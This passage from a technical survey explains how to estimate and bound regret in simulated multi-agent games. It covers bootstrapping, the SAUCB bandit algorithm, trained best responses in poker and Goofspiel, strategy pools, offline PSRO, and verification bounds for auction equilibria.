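The solution's regret in the first resampled table was 0.14. Over 50 resamples, the average was 0.24, the median was 0.16 and the 95% level was 0.72. An analyst would report that regret is probably below 0.72. The exact restricted-game regret is 0.01, which is lower than the regret in nearly all the resamples.

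Bootstrapped regrets tend to be too high when the true regret is near zero, because noise can push a regret above zero but never below it. The 95% level here depends on only the two or three highest of 50 values, so a serious application would use more resamples. In other tests, Wiedenbeck and colleagues found that bootstrapped regrets often matched actual regrets well. They also used the bootstrap to decide where to add runs and when to stop, which worked better than common rules of thumb.

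However, the bootstrap lacks the guarantees of Hoeffding's or Bennett's inequality. Suppose a strategy has a 1% chance of losing 100 in any run, which lowers its expected payoff by 1. A sample of 20 runs has an 82% chance of containing no such loss. No resample would then contain one either, and the bootstrap would give a narrow range around a payoff estimate that is too high.

### Bounding the regret of one profile

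In *Bounding Regret in Empirical Games*, Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues (2020) aim to find, for a given profile, an interval of width W that contains its regret with high probability, using as few simulation runs as possible. This doesn't require an accurate payoff table or knowing which deviation is best. If two deviations have nearly the same gain, telling them apart could take a very large number of runs and would hardly change the regret estimate.

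They treat the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to divide a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. In a symmetric game, let pₖ be the probability of strategy k in the profile, and let Dₖ be the payoff from playing k while everyone else follows the profile. Each run gives one sample of Dₖ for a strategy that the program chooses. The gain from switching to strategy i is the expected value of

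Dᵢ − Σₖ pₖDₖ.

Every gain therefore combines samples from several strategies, and the samples that measure the profile's own payoff help to estimate all the gains. Let cₖ be the size of the weight on Dₖ in this expression, which is 1 − pᵢ for strategy i itself and pₖ for the others. If the program has run strategy k Tₖ times, the gain lies within

B = √( 2g² ln(1/δ) Σₖ cₖ²/Tₖ )

of its estimate, except with a small probability set by δ. The number g measures the spread of the payoffs, and g² is at most 1/4 if they lie between 0 and 1.

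Their algorithm, SAUCB, runs each strategy once and then repeats these steps:

1. Add B to the estimated gain of each deviation, and pick the deviation with the highest total.
2. Run the strategy that would narrow this deviation's interval most, which is the one with the highest cₖ/Tₖ.
3. Recalculate the intervals, and stop if the interval for the deviation with the highest total is no wider than W.

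Suppose the profile mixes strategies A and B equally and the leading deviation is C. The weights are 1 for C and 0.5 each for A and B, so the program runs C about twice as often as A or B.

When the algorithm stops, it reports the leading deviation's interval. If all the intervals are correct, this one contains the regret, even if the leading deviation is not the best one. Its upper end is at least as high as every other interval's, so no deviation can gain more than that. Its lower end is no higher than the leading deviation's gain, which is no higher than the regret.

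Jecmen and colleagues prove that with K strategies, SAUCB needs at most on the order of K + K ln(1/δ)/W² runs, so halving the width W takes about four times as many. Their detailed bound also shows that SAUCB saves runs by not identifying the best deviation. Methods that do identify it need a number of runs proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between the best gain and the second best. In SAUCB's bound, W replaces any difference smaller than W. If Δ is 0.001 and W is 0.05, this makes the 1/Δ² term 2,500 times smaller.

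They tested SAUCB on three artificial problems with 20 strategies, payoffs of 0 or 1, a width of 0.05 and 95% confidence. In the first, one strategy earned 0.5 on average, five earned 0.42 and fourteen earned 0.38. The profile mixed all 20 equally and had a regret of 0.104. With g² at 1/4, their detailed bound guarantees that about 164,000 runs are enough. Under Hoeffding's inequality, estimating every payoff accurately enough for the uniform guarantee to give the same width would take about 428,000 runs.

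In the other two problems, the two best strategies earned 0.5 and 0.48 and the other eighteen earned 0.37. The profile mixed five strategies, including only one of the top two. Over 100 trials of each problem, SAUCB produced narrower intervals at every stage than its competitors, which included running all strategies equally often and an existing algorithm that tries to identify the best deviation. Another competitor, which estimated the best payoff and the profile's payoff separately, also did poorly. It had the same theoretical growth rate as SAUCB but didn't share samples between the two estimates.

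SAUCB's rule for choosing which strategy to run mattered most in the first problem. A variant that picked the leading deviation the same way, but divided runs equally among the strategies in its formula, did no better there than running everything equally. In the other two problems, the variant was almost as good as SAUCB.

The larger test used a stock-market simulator and two equilibria from an earlier study. Jecmen and colleagues asked for a 95% confidence interval of width 0.1. SAUCB reached it with fewer simulator runs than the other algorithms, in about six hours per setting, but they tried each algorithm only once in each setting.

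The width of 0.1 is in rescaled units rather than the market's own, because the simulated profits included enormous outliers. Scaling the full range to between 0 and 1 would have made almost all payoffs look identical. So they first sampled 10,000 payoffs and scaled the middle half to run from 0 to 1, setting anything below the 25th percentile to 0 and anything above the 75th to 1.

Clamping changes the quantity being measured, because about half of the payoffs lose their actual size. Suppose, on the new scale, one strategy always earns 0.5. Another earns 0.6 in 99 runs out of 100 and loses 100 in the remaining one. Its expected payoff is about −0.41, so switching to it lowers a trader's expected payoff by about 0.91. After clamping, the loss of 100 counts as 0, the average becomes 0.594, and switching appears to gain 0.094. Clamping can also hide a real gain if a strategy's advantage comes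 from rare large profits. The interval is therefore valid for regret measured in clamped payoffs. It doesn't bound regret in expected profit, and the best deviation may differ between the two measures.

### Strategies outside the list

These intervals apply only to the listed strategies. A 95% confidence level accounts for sampling error in the simulated runs, which contain no information about strategies that were not simulated. To learn how much a bidder who plans for later goods would gain in the three-bidder auction, an analyst would have to write or train one. The list also omits shading factors that fall between the listed ones, and bounding the gain from those requires assumptions about how payoffs change with the factor.

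## Testing a profile against trained and collected strategies

To find out whether a bidder who plans for later goods could beat the equilibrium of the three-bidder auction, an analyst can train one. Two bidders keep shading at 0.3 while a learning program bids in the third seat. Since the other two never change, the program can treat them as part of its surroundings, like the random valuations, and learn by trial and error. With perfect training it would arrive at an exact best response. The same procedure works for any profile σ:

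1. Fix the strategies of everyone except player i. If an opponent mixes, draw one of that opponent's strategies before each game.
2. Train a strategy for player i with reinforcement learning, tree search or both, using player i's payoff as the reward.
3. Stop training. Play new games with the trained strategy and with the original profile, and compare player i's average payoffs.
4. Do the same for the other players, then take the largest gain or add the gains up.

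The trained strategy's gain, like that of any other deviation, is a lower bound on true-game regret, apart from sampling error. If the trained bidder gains 3.0 on average, with a standard error of 0.5, the analyst can be 95% confident that regret is at least 2.2. An average gain of −3.0 would mean only that this attempt at training found no improvement.

### Tree search against a known opponent

A response learner can do better if it has access to the opponent's strategy as well as the opponent's moves. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues use this access in *Approximate exploitability*. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many possible continuations. Before each move, it repeats these steps:

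1. Use the opponent's strategy and the moves so far to work out how likely each hidden situation is, and draw one at random.
2. Play forward from there. The opponent follows the fixed strategy, while the responder favours moves that have earned well, that the network recommends or that the search has rarely tried.
3. On reaching a new position, add it to the search tree and use the network's estimate of its value. If the game is over, use the actual result.
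4. Update the averages for every move along the way.

After many repetitions, the responder chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one. The network then trains on the results of whole games and the search's choices, which improves later searches.

Knowledge of the opponent helps most in step 1. In the Kuhn poker example from the section on exact best responses, the first player always bets with a king and bets half the time with a jack. A second player who holds a queen and faces a bet should therefore expect a king two-thirds of the time. An older form of the search ignores these probabilities and may never find the best response, however long it runs. Calculating the probabilities requires few enough hidden situations to list. If the opponent's strategy is slow to run, or the analyst can observe only its moves, the analyst can use an approximation during the search. This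 may weaken the response, but the response's gain against the real opponent is still a valid lower bound on regret.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method where they knew the exact answer. These are the shares of the best response's winnings that it achieved against four very weak opponents:

| Opponent | Leduc poker | Limit Texas hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 98% | 90% |
| Always raises | 99% | 89% |
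| Calls or raises with equal probability | 100% | 94% |
| Always calls | 99% | 97% |

Limit hold'em has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, so 90% is a strong result, but each experiment used about 130 specialised chips. Local best response, an earlier method that Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling designed for poker, is much faster. It looks only a few moves ahead and usually values a position as though both players would check or call from then on. Against the random player in limit hold'em, it found only 65% of the available winnings. Against the player who always calls, it did slightly better than ISMCTS-BR because its assumption about the opponent was exactly right.

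Timbers and colleagues also tried less obvious opponents, which they made by running CFR+, a faster form of counterfactual regret minimisation, for only ten rounds so that the strategies would still be exploitable. Across three small versions of the card game Goofspiel and four small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard, ISMCTS-BR found between 95% and 99.9% of exact NashConv. The same miss is a larger share of the regret when a profile is closer to equilibrium, since 0.01 is 1% of a regret of 1 but half of a regret of 0.02. Analysts mostly need this test for profiles they hope are near equilibrium, where only small gains remain. Success against weak opponents is only modest evidence that a learner will find those gains.

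Exact comparisons are becoming possible in larger games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) released programs that compute exact exploitability in five large games. Across 7,000 training runs, it found that learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation did not outperform general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a strategy towards actions that earned more. An analyst with a still larger game could first test a response learner on one of these five to see how much of the exact regret it recovers.

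### Why training misses the best response

In a new game, the analyst usually can't compute the oracle error γ, the amount by which the response falls short of the best one, and γ can be large.

The program can find only strategies that its design can represent. Suppose the opponent in ten rounds of matching pennies chooses at random, with equal probability, to show heads in every round or tails in every round. A program without memory breaks even on average whatever it does, so it finds no gain over a player who was already breaking even. A program that remembers the first round wins the other nine, for an expected gain of 9. Mixed profiles from empirical games usually have this form, in which a player picks a strategy at random before play and then keeps to it.

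A program that can represent the best response may still never find it. Suppose a player can profit only through one particular sequence of ten moves, with four options at each. Random play finds the sequence about once in a million games. Until then, the program gets no reward for getting part of the sequence right, and its results look the same as they would against an unbeatable opponent. One remedy is to start with an easier version of the task. Timbers and colleagues trained a response in Go against progressively stronger versions of its opponent, and it won around 90% of its games, compared with 20% to 40% in their earlier tests without this preparation.

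The result also depends on the program's settings, such as how fast it learns, how long it explores and which actions it may consider. Against one fixed poker strategy, local best response did anything from losing 867 milliblinds per hand to winning 46, depending on the bet sizes it could use. Settings that suit one opponent may also fail against another. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, tried 300 combinations of settings for Leduc poker. The best combination against individual opponents used 3,000 training steps, while the best against a mixture of the same opponents used 100,000. The mixture is harder because the learner can't see which opponent it has drawn.

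### Errors in opposite directions

Sampling noise can push the regret estimate up, since the largest of several noisy gain estimates is too high on average. This bias cannot be relied on to make up for weak training. Suppose an analyst trains 20 responses to each of two profiles and estimates each response's gain independently, with a standard error of 0.1.

| | Profile far from equilibrium | Exact equilibrium |
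|---|---|---|
| True regret | 1 | 0 |
| True gain of every trained response | 0.4 | 0 |
| Largest of the 20 estimates, on average | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| New estimate for the selected response, on average | 0.4 | 0 |

The largest estimate is 0.41 too low for one profile and 0.19 too high for the other. Simulating more games would reduce the noise, but the estimate for the first profile would fall towards 0.4, further from the truth. Better training would raise the 0.4 without reducing the noise. The two errors have separate causes, so there is no reason to expect them to be equal. Re-estimating the selected response with new games removes the upward error and makes the estimate a lower bound again.

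### Repeated training in larger games

Tomáš Holeček and Viliam Lisý used repeated training to evaluate *NashDreamer*, their method for training agents partly inside a learned imitation of a game. In 13-card Goofspiel and five-by-five Battleship, which are too large to compute regret exactly, they trained ten responses to each profile from each seat, each starting from a different random setting of the network. Each response trained for 3,000 steps, a tenth of the longest training the profiles received, because they reasoned that beating a fixed opponent is easier than finding an equilibrium. They then played each response for 100,000 games, took the best result for each seat and added the two results.

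For one NashDreamer profile in Battleship, taking the best of ten responses gave a sum-regret of 0.82, while the average of the ten gave 0.61. Most of that gap reflects real differences between the responses, because noise can explain very little of it. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the standard error over 100,000 games is at most about 0.003, so picking the best of ten equally good responses would raise each seat's result by about 0.005. An eleventh attempt might have done better still.

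Holeček and Lisý also checked whether each response earned at least as much as the strategy it replaced. If it earned less, the training budget was too small. None of their best-of-ten results failed this check. When they averaged the responses instead, one result failed, for two of the ten separately trained copies of a profile. That result came from the method with the lowest measured regret in Goofspiel, whose profiles would be the hardest to find an improvement against. The check catches only the worst failures, because a response that gains 0.1 when 0.5 is available still passes.

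In the main Goofspiel comparison, a policy-gradient method had a final sum-regret of 0.36 on its own and 0.17 inside NashDreamer. Head-to-head matches in Goofspiel showed no difference between NashDreamer and competing methods. The two results are compatible because a match measures performance against one opponent, while regret depends on the opponent that best exploits a player. Holeček and Lisý consider the regret estimate more reliable, but warn against comparing it with exact values or with results from a different training budget.

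Giving two profiles the same training budget doesn't make a comparison fair if one is harder to learn to exploit. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues trained responses to a player who always folds and to a strategy from seven rounds of CFR+. The two have almost identical exact exploitabilities, at 1 and 1.01, but learning to exploit the CFR+ strategy took more training. A test with little training would have made the CFR+ strategy look closer to equilibrium than the player who always folds.

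### Reusing strategies from several runs

Training several responses to every profile takes a lot of computation, and studies that compare methods may need to evaluate hundreds of profiles. The analyst can use less computation by pooling strategies from several existing runs and checking whether any of them gains against the profile. Testing six pooled strategies against an opponent who mixes ten requires 60 pairings, or 1,800 games at 30 games per pairing, and no training.

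Smith and colleagues call the result proxy regret. Let Xᵢ be the strategies that player i has accumulated in the run under evaluation, and let Eᵢ be a fixed set of evaluation strategies from separate runs. Then

proxy regretᵢ(σ) = max( 0, max over sᵢ in Eᵢ ∪ Xᵢ of [ uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ] )

The outer maximum cuts the result off at zero because every strategy in the fixed set may do worse than the player's current one, while true regret is never negative, since the player can always keep that strategy. With exact payoffs, the cut-off makes no difference if the set contains every strategy that player i is mixing, because the best of them earns at least the mixture's average. It matters when the analyst tests only outside strategies, or when noise makes every estimated gain negative. The cut-off also adds a small upward bias. If a single candidate has a true gain of zero and a normally distributed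 error, replacing negative estimates with zero raises the average estimate to about 0.4 standard errors.

The fixed set ensures that every run is tested against some of the same strategies. Without it, a run that had found few strategies could appear to have low regret because it had few deviations to test. Smith and colleagues used six evaluation strategies in most games and estimated each payoff from 30 games. They applied the test to two versions of PSRO designed to need less training, which train against one opponent strategy at a time instead of a mixture. In a small version of Gathering, a game about harvesting apples that regrow faster when more are left nearby, one of these versions used a quarter of the training that ordinary PSRO did and reached about 30% lower proxy regret.

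They also checked whether the evaluation strategies were varied by comparing the strategies' choices in situations that came up when they played each other. This gave about 171,000 distinct situations in the small Gathering game and 282 in Leduc poker. Variety makes a pool more useful, but a pool of six strategies that differ in almost every situation can still leave out a profitable deviation.

### When the pool reverses the ranking

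A pool could understate every profile's regret and still rank the profiles correctly. Wang and colleagues tested this in Leduc poker, where they could compare the pool with exact best responses. They ran three versions of PSRO three times each: double oracle, projected replicator dynamics and fictitious play (PSRO with a uniform solver). Each run produced 150 strategies per player, so the combined game had 1,350 per player and about 1.8 million profiles. The separate runs had covered a ninth of those profiles, and the rest needed new simulations.

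The regret of each run's equilibria was calculated twice, once with exact best responses and once with only the strategies in the combined game. Fictitious play had the highest regret of the three methods by the exact measure but the lowest in the combined game, so an analyst who relied on the combined game would have picked the worst method as the best.

Suppose, for example, that the pool for rock-paper-scissors contains rock and scissors but no paper. In one profile both players always play rock, and in the other both play rock or scissors with equal probability.

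| Profile | Largest gain with the pool | Largest gain with any strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 |
| Half rock, half scissors | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Always playing rock looks like an equilibrium because the strategy that beats it is not in the pool. The best deviation from the mixture is rock, which is in the pool, so the mixture's estimated regret is exact. The estimate for always playing rock is 1 point too low. Since the true regrets differ by only 0.5, the estimates put the two profiles in the wrong order.

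Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the result in Leduc poker. One method may find strategies that do very well against the other methods' profiles, while the others find none that do as well against its profiles. Fictitious play also trains against a broad mixture, which may make its strategies harder for the other two methods' strategies to exploit. The design of the test may also have contributed. Double oracle trains a response to each of its equilibria and adds it to the pool, so the pool contained a response trained specifically against nearly every double-oracle profile in the comparison. Fictitious play trains its responses against uniform mixtures, but the comparison used the equilibria of its models, and none of its responses were trained against those.

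The same concern applies to the Gathering results, because Smith and colleagues took their evaluation strategies from separate runs of ordinary PSRO. Those strategies may be better at exploiting profiles from PSRO than profiles from the new methods, which would exaggerate the new methods' advantage. The exact results from Leduc poker don't show whether this effect exists in Gathering or how large it is.

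Enlarging the pool can only raise the estimate towards the true regret, but the order of the profiles may change several times as the pool grows, and 1,350 strategies per player were not enough in one of the smallest forms of poker. Wang and colleagues note that pools are more trustworthy in transitive games, where strategies can be ranked from weak to strong and each beats all those below it. In other games, a fairer comparison would train new responses to every profile under evaluation, with the same budget for each, and add them all to the pool.

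### Learning from recorded games

Both tests need a simulator that can play out deviations. An analyst who has only a fixed set of records, such as those of past negotiations, can't determine the regret of a solution if the records leave out relevant deviations. Suppose that in every recorded game both players chose action A and earned 5. In one possible game, a player who switched to B would earn 4, and in another that player would earn 9. Both games would produce the same records, so the analyst can't determine whether the regret of choosing A is 0, as in the first game, or 4, as in the second.

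To verify an equilibrium from recorded play, an analyst needs data that cover the equilibrium and everything that could happen when one player deviates from it. This is rarely possible in a large game. The analyst can train a model on the records and calculate regret inside it, but the model has to extrapolate for actions that nobody tried. It can overestimate or underestimate the payoffs of those actions, so a response trained in the model can give a regret that is too high or too low, even without sampling noise. The gain from a trained response is guaranteed to be a lower bound on true-game regret only when the analyst measures it in the true game.

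Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, accept that they can't verify an equilibrium from fixed data and look for profiles that are more likely to have low regret. They train four neural networks on the records and use them in place of the simulator. Where the networks predict very different rewards, the data probably say little about what would happen. Their method, COffeE-PSRO, changes PSRO in three ways:

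- It subtracts a penalty from a new strategy's reward wherever the networks disagree.
- In some training games the opponent moves at random, and the new strategy learns only to avoid disagreement. This favours strategies whose possible deviations the data cover better.
- The solver uses the highest and lowest payoffs that the networks predict, and looks for a profile with low worst-case regret.

Disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't bound the error, because all four networks can make the same mistake.

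Nguyen and Wellman evaluated the results in the real simulator. Each run lasted 40 rounds. They trained new responses in the true game to the profiles from the last 20 rounds, using 200,000 training steps for each. They pooled these with the strategies that the run had learned from the records, simulated every entry in the enlarged table 1,000 times and reported the sum-regret. With about 60 strategies and two interchangeable players, this took nearly two million games per run. The enlarged table includes a response trained against each late profile, which avoids the worst problem with Wang and colleagues' combined game. If profiles from neighbouring rounds are similar, a response to one may also serve as an extra attempt at a best response to another. The reported regrets are still lower bounds, apart from sampling error, and Nguyen and Wellman did not tune the response learner's settings.

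The test game was a bargaining game much like the one Konicki and colleagues used, but without the outside offers. The whole set of items is worth roughly 17 to a player on average. Some records came from players who moved at random, and others from a mixture of five equilibria that PSRO had found with the simulator. The table compares the new method with ordinary PSRO inside a learned model, averaged over ten runs. The same solver picked the final profile in both cases.

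| Recorded games | Source of the records | Sum-regret, learned model only | Sum-regret, COffeE-PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Random play | 4.88 | 3.98 |
| 1,000 | Random play | 3.68 | 2.12 |
| 2,000 | Random play | 2.79 | 1.40 |
| 500 | Equilibrium play | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | Equilibrium play | 1.01 | 1.22 |
| 2,000 | Equilibrium play | 0.96 | 0.64 |

The improvement was statistically significant at all three sizes when the records came from random play, but not when they came from equilibrium play. With 1,000 games of equilibrium play, the simpler method did slightly better.

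Another alternative mixes the final solution with an imitation of the recorded players. This did slightly better than COffeE-PSRO with 500 random games, where the data were too thin for the networks' disagreement to help much. It did much worse with records of equilibrium play, because a mixture of several equilibria need not be an equilibrium. In the concert game from the first section, suppose half the recorded pairs went to Bach and half to Stravinsky. Two players who imitate the records would each choose a concert at random, with equal odds, and often end up at different ones.

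Accurate payoff predictions did not guarantee low regret either. Stronger penalties made the model's payoff predictions more accurate by keeping the strategies closer to the data, but they could also rule out good strategies. With the second part of the method held at its best setting, penalty weights of 2, 4 and 6 gave regrets of 2.26, 2.12 and 3.75. Nguyen and Wellman chose the weight of 4 by measuring regret in the true game, and used it for all the datasets. An analyst who has only records couldn't choose it that way, so the results may be somewhat better than the method would achieve in practice.

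### What to report with a learned regret

A small measured gain means little unless readers can judge how thorough the search was. For the auction, a useful report might state that the best of ten trained bidders gained an average of 0.2 over 10,000 new auctions, with a standard error of 0.1. It would also state that each bidder trained for a million auctions and could remember all earlier prices, and that none of 60 strategies from six other runs gained more.

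A description of the training budget should give the number of games and updates, and preferably include a plot of the gain during training. If the gain was still rising at the end, the budget was too small. The number of restarts matters because a rare success is easy to miss. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding a profitable deviation, all ten of ten attempts will miss it about 35% of the time. Reporting the gain from every restart, rather than only the best, helps readers judge whether more attempts would be worthwhile.

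The policy class covers what the response could observe and remember and which actions it could take. For a pool, readers need to know which methods and runs produced the strategies, and whether any of those strategies were trained against the profile under test. The standard error should come from games not used to train or select the response.

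## Upper bounds on regret in auctions and other structured games

The gain from a trained response is only a lower bound on regret. To certify that a profile is an ε-equilibrium, an analyst needs an upper bound, a number that no strategy's gain exceeds, and a failed search for a better response can't supply one. The same limit applies to *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025), which trains neural networks to produce responses in games with continuous actions.

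An upper bound on regret requires some knowledge of the untried strategies. In the simplest case, we know that the payoff can't change much between neighbouring strategies.

### A bound from smooth payoffs

Suppose a firm chooses one number between 0 and 1, such as the share of its budget to spend on advertising, while its rivals' choices stay fixed. The analyst knows that the firm's expected payoff changes by at most L per unit of this number, and tests choices spaced h apart. Every untested choice is within h/2 of a tested one, so it beats the best tested choice by at most Lh/2. The oracle error of 0.055 for the continuous game in the section on stopping rules comes from the same argument.

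With L = 2 and h = 0.01, the analyst tests 101 choices and could miss at most 0.01. If the best tested choice gains 0.03, the firm's regret is at most 0.04.

Simulated payoffs add sampling error. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 166,000 runs per choice are enough to estimate all 101 payoffs and that of the firm's current strategy to within 0.005 with 95% confidence. Each gain is then within 0.01 of its estimate. An estimated best gain of 0.03 would mean a regret of at most 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.05.

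The number of tests grows quickly if the firm has to choose several numbers at once. If its payoff changes by at most 2 per unit of each number, the possible errors add up, so the tests must be closer together to keep the total error at 0.01.

| Numbers to choose | Spacing | Choices to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 101 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 40,401 |
| 3 | 0.0033 | 27 million |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 26 billion |

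A bidding strategy is harder still because it specifies a bid for every value the bidder might have, but the analyst can often check these values one at a time.

### Gains at one value and on average

A bidder's private value is what the good is worth to that bidder. The bidder knows this value, but the others know only its probability distribution. In a one-round auction, the bidder only has to choose a bid, so the analyst can look for the best bid at each value instead of searching over functions from values to bids.

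The analyst can then report either the average gain over all values (the ex ante gain) or the largest gain at any single value (the ex interim gain). True-game regret uses the average, because a strategy's expected payoff averages over every random draw, including the bidder's own value.

A bidder's largest possible gain at any one value can be much greater than their average gain over all values. Suppose two bidders compete for one good, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half their value, so a bidder with value v wins with probability v and earns v²/2 on average. Suppose one bidder follows this rule but bids zero whenever their value is above 0.99. At a value of 1, that bidder could gain 0.5 by bidding half their value instead, but their average gain over all values would be only about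 0.005.

A bound on a bidder's regret at the value where regret is highest also bounds the bidder's average regret across values. It is the better test of whether bidders would follow a strategy, because they know their values when they bid.

### Bounding gains between tested values

Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, study auctions in which bidders can bid on bundles of goods. Their algorithm searches for an equilibrium and then verifies it in a separate step, because the shortcuts that speed up a search can make its result look closer to equilibrium than it is. In an extreme case, if a model allowed only bids of zero, no bidder in the model could gain by deviating, so the search would report an exact equilibrium. The verification step therefore looks for better bids without the search's restrictions.

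The bound covers every value, although the algorithm tests only some of them. It assumes that a bidder's payoff is the value of what they win minus what they pay, that values are bounded, and that the bidders' values are independent. For a bidder who wants one good, the argument goes as follows:

1. Fix a bid. Its chance of winning and its expected payment don't depend on the bidder's own value, so the expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against that value.
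2. The best possible payoff at each value is the highest of these lines. It therefore forms a convex curve, which between two tested values never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints.
3. Convert the bidder's strategy into steps, with the same bid for all values from one tested value up to the next. The bidder's current payoff between them is then also a straight line.
4. The gap between two straight lines is largest at one end. The larger of the two end gaps therefore bounds the gain at every value in between.

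In the two-bidder auction, suppose the analyst tests the values 0.5 and 0.6, and the bidder bids 0.25 at every value from 0.5 to 0.6. That bid wins half the time, so it earns 0.125 at a value of 0.5 and 0.175 at 0.6. The best possible payoffs are 0.125 and 0.18, which leaves gaps of 0 and 0.005. A bidder with a value in this interval can therefore gain at most 0.005 by changing its bid. With tested values 0.01 apart, the bound would be a hundred times smaller.

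This argument works for any payment rule, even if a bidder's payoff jumps when their bid overtakes another, because it extends the bound to values between those checked and doesn't need to do the same for bids. For bidders who want several bundles, Bosshard and colleagues divide the possible values into boxes and check the corners of each box.

The first test of the algorithm was an auction of two goods, in which two local bidders each want a different good and a global bidder wants both. The test covered 16 combinations of payment rules and value distributions, with 50 runs of each. All 800 runs met the target of a gain below 0.00001, where the local bidders' values go up to 1, and the median run took 107 seconds. In half of the combinations, the local bidders' values were correlated, so the upper bound doesn't apply and the fallback is to report the largest gain found at closely spaced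 values, which is a lower bound. In the other eight combinations, the upper and lower bounds were very close with 512 tested values and matched to machine precision with 8,192.

The algorithm's results for one payment rule also did not match a published equilibrium formula. The economists who had derived the formula confirmed that it was wrong and corrected it.

The larger test had six bidders and eight goods, with each bidder interested in two bundles. The highest possible value of a bundle was 1 for four of the bidders and 2 for the other two. A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour.

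| Payment rule | Tested values | Bound on the gain | Search (core-hours) | Verification (core-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 25 × 25 | 0.0097 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| First-price | 100 × 100 | 0.0019 | 82.6 | 115.2 |
| VCG-nearest | 16 × 16 | 0.0091 | 38.0 | 120.3 |
| VCG-nearest | 35 × 35 | 0.0019 | 959.7 | 2,961.0 |

Under the first-price rule, winners pay what they bid. The VCG-nearest rule sets payments as close as possible to those of an auction where honest bidding is optimal, while keeping them high enough that no group of bidders would offer the seller more. Runs with this rule take longer because the program must solve an optimisation problem to price each simulated auction. Verification used more than half of the computing time in every run. Making the first-price bound five times tighter took about 60 times as much computation.

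The weak point is the calculation at the tested values. The proof requires the best possible payoff at those values, but the algorithm looks for it with pattern search, which tries bids around the current best one and narrows its range when none is better. Pattern search can settle on a bid that is only locally best, so the supposed upper bound may be too low. The expected payoffs are also averages over simulated auctions, 200,000 in the more accurate runs, without confidence intervals. Bosshard and colleagues acknowledge both approximations.

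The upper and lower bounds agree in the small auction, but both rely on the same search, which could still have missed a better bid. The known equilibrium formulas are better evidence that it didn't, since the computed bids differed from them by at most 0.0039. No such formula exists for the auction with eight goods. The figure of 0.0019 for that auction is guaranteed to hold for values between the tested ones only if the search found the best bids at the tested ones.

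### Payoffs that jump

To certify the best bid at a given value, the analyst has to bound the gains from untested bids. The smoothness argument, that nearby bids earn similar payoffs, fails for a single simulated auction because raising a bid by a tiny amount can turn a loss into a win.

*Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) addresses a narrower version of this problem, using a sample of bidders' values to estimate how much a bidder could gain by misreporting their own value when everyone else reports honestly. An advertising exchange could use the estimate to see how strongly a first-price auction would reward misreporting.

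In one example, a bidder with a value of 1 faces four sampled opposing bids and tests bids of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

| Opposing bids | Best tested bid earns | Best possible bid earns | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Four bids from 0.775 to 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the second row, a bid just above 0.85 wins every time and earns 0.15. The tested bids either lose every time or win at a price equal to the good's full value.

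The grid misses more in the second row because the opposing bids are close together. Balcan and colleagues measure this clustering with a property called dispersion. Suppose that, for any bid, at most k of the N sampled auctions have a payoff jump within w of it. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and change by at most L per unit of bid away from the jumps, then moving a bid by at most w changes the average payoff by at most Lw + 2k/N. They prove that the jumps are spread out enough in several kinds of auction, provided that the bidders' values are not too concentrated. With a suitably fine grid, the total error then falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

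Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, extend this to bidders who don't bid their true values. The opposing bids must now be spread out, so the theorem requires each strategy's bids to change neither too quickly nor too slowly as the value changes. Bidding half of one's value meets this condition, but bidding the same amount for many different values doesn't, and bidders may do that when the auction has a minimum price or their budgets are limited. The condition also excludes the step strategies that Bosshard and colleagues need for their bound, so this theorem can't simply fill the gap in their verification.

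For independent values, the guarantee bounds the gain at the worst value by the largest gain on a grid of values and bids, plus allowances for sampling and for jumps. Unlike Bosshard and colleagues' calculation, it accounts for every approximation, but the allowances can be large. In the two-bidder auction, where a bidder earns only 0.17 on average, Pieroth and Sandholm's formulas give a total allowance of about 0.18 with a million sampled bids and 95% confidence, even on an extremely fine grid. Most of that comes from the jumps. With 100 million samples, the total falls to about 0.02.

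A first-price auction for one good doesn't need a grid of bids. Raising a bid between two neighbouring opposing bids in the sample raises the price without winning more often. The best reply to the sample is therefore just above one of the opposing bids, unless the bidder does better by losing. Checking those points would have found both of the missed payoffs in the table, and it leaves no error from untested bids in the sample average.

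When bidders' values are correlated, the distribution of opposing bids depends on the bidder's own estimate. For example, if two companies have each surveyed the same oil field, a high estimate by one makes a high estimate by the other more likely. No two samples will contain exactly the same estimate, so Pieroth and Sandholm group samples with similar estimates and add an allowance for how much the distribution varies within each group. Narrower groups reduce this allowance but contain fewer samples.

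This version bounds only the average gain. Balcan and colleagues had published a similar guarantee for correlated values but retracted it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out that it ignored strategies whose bids vary with the bidder's value.

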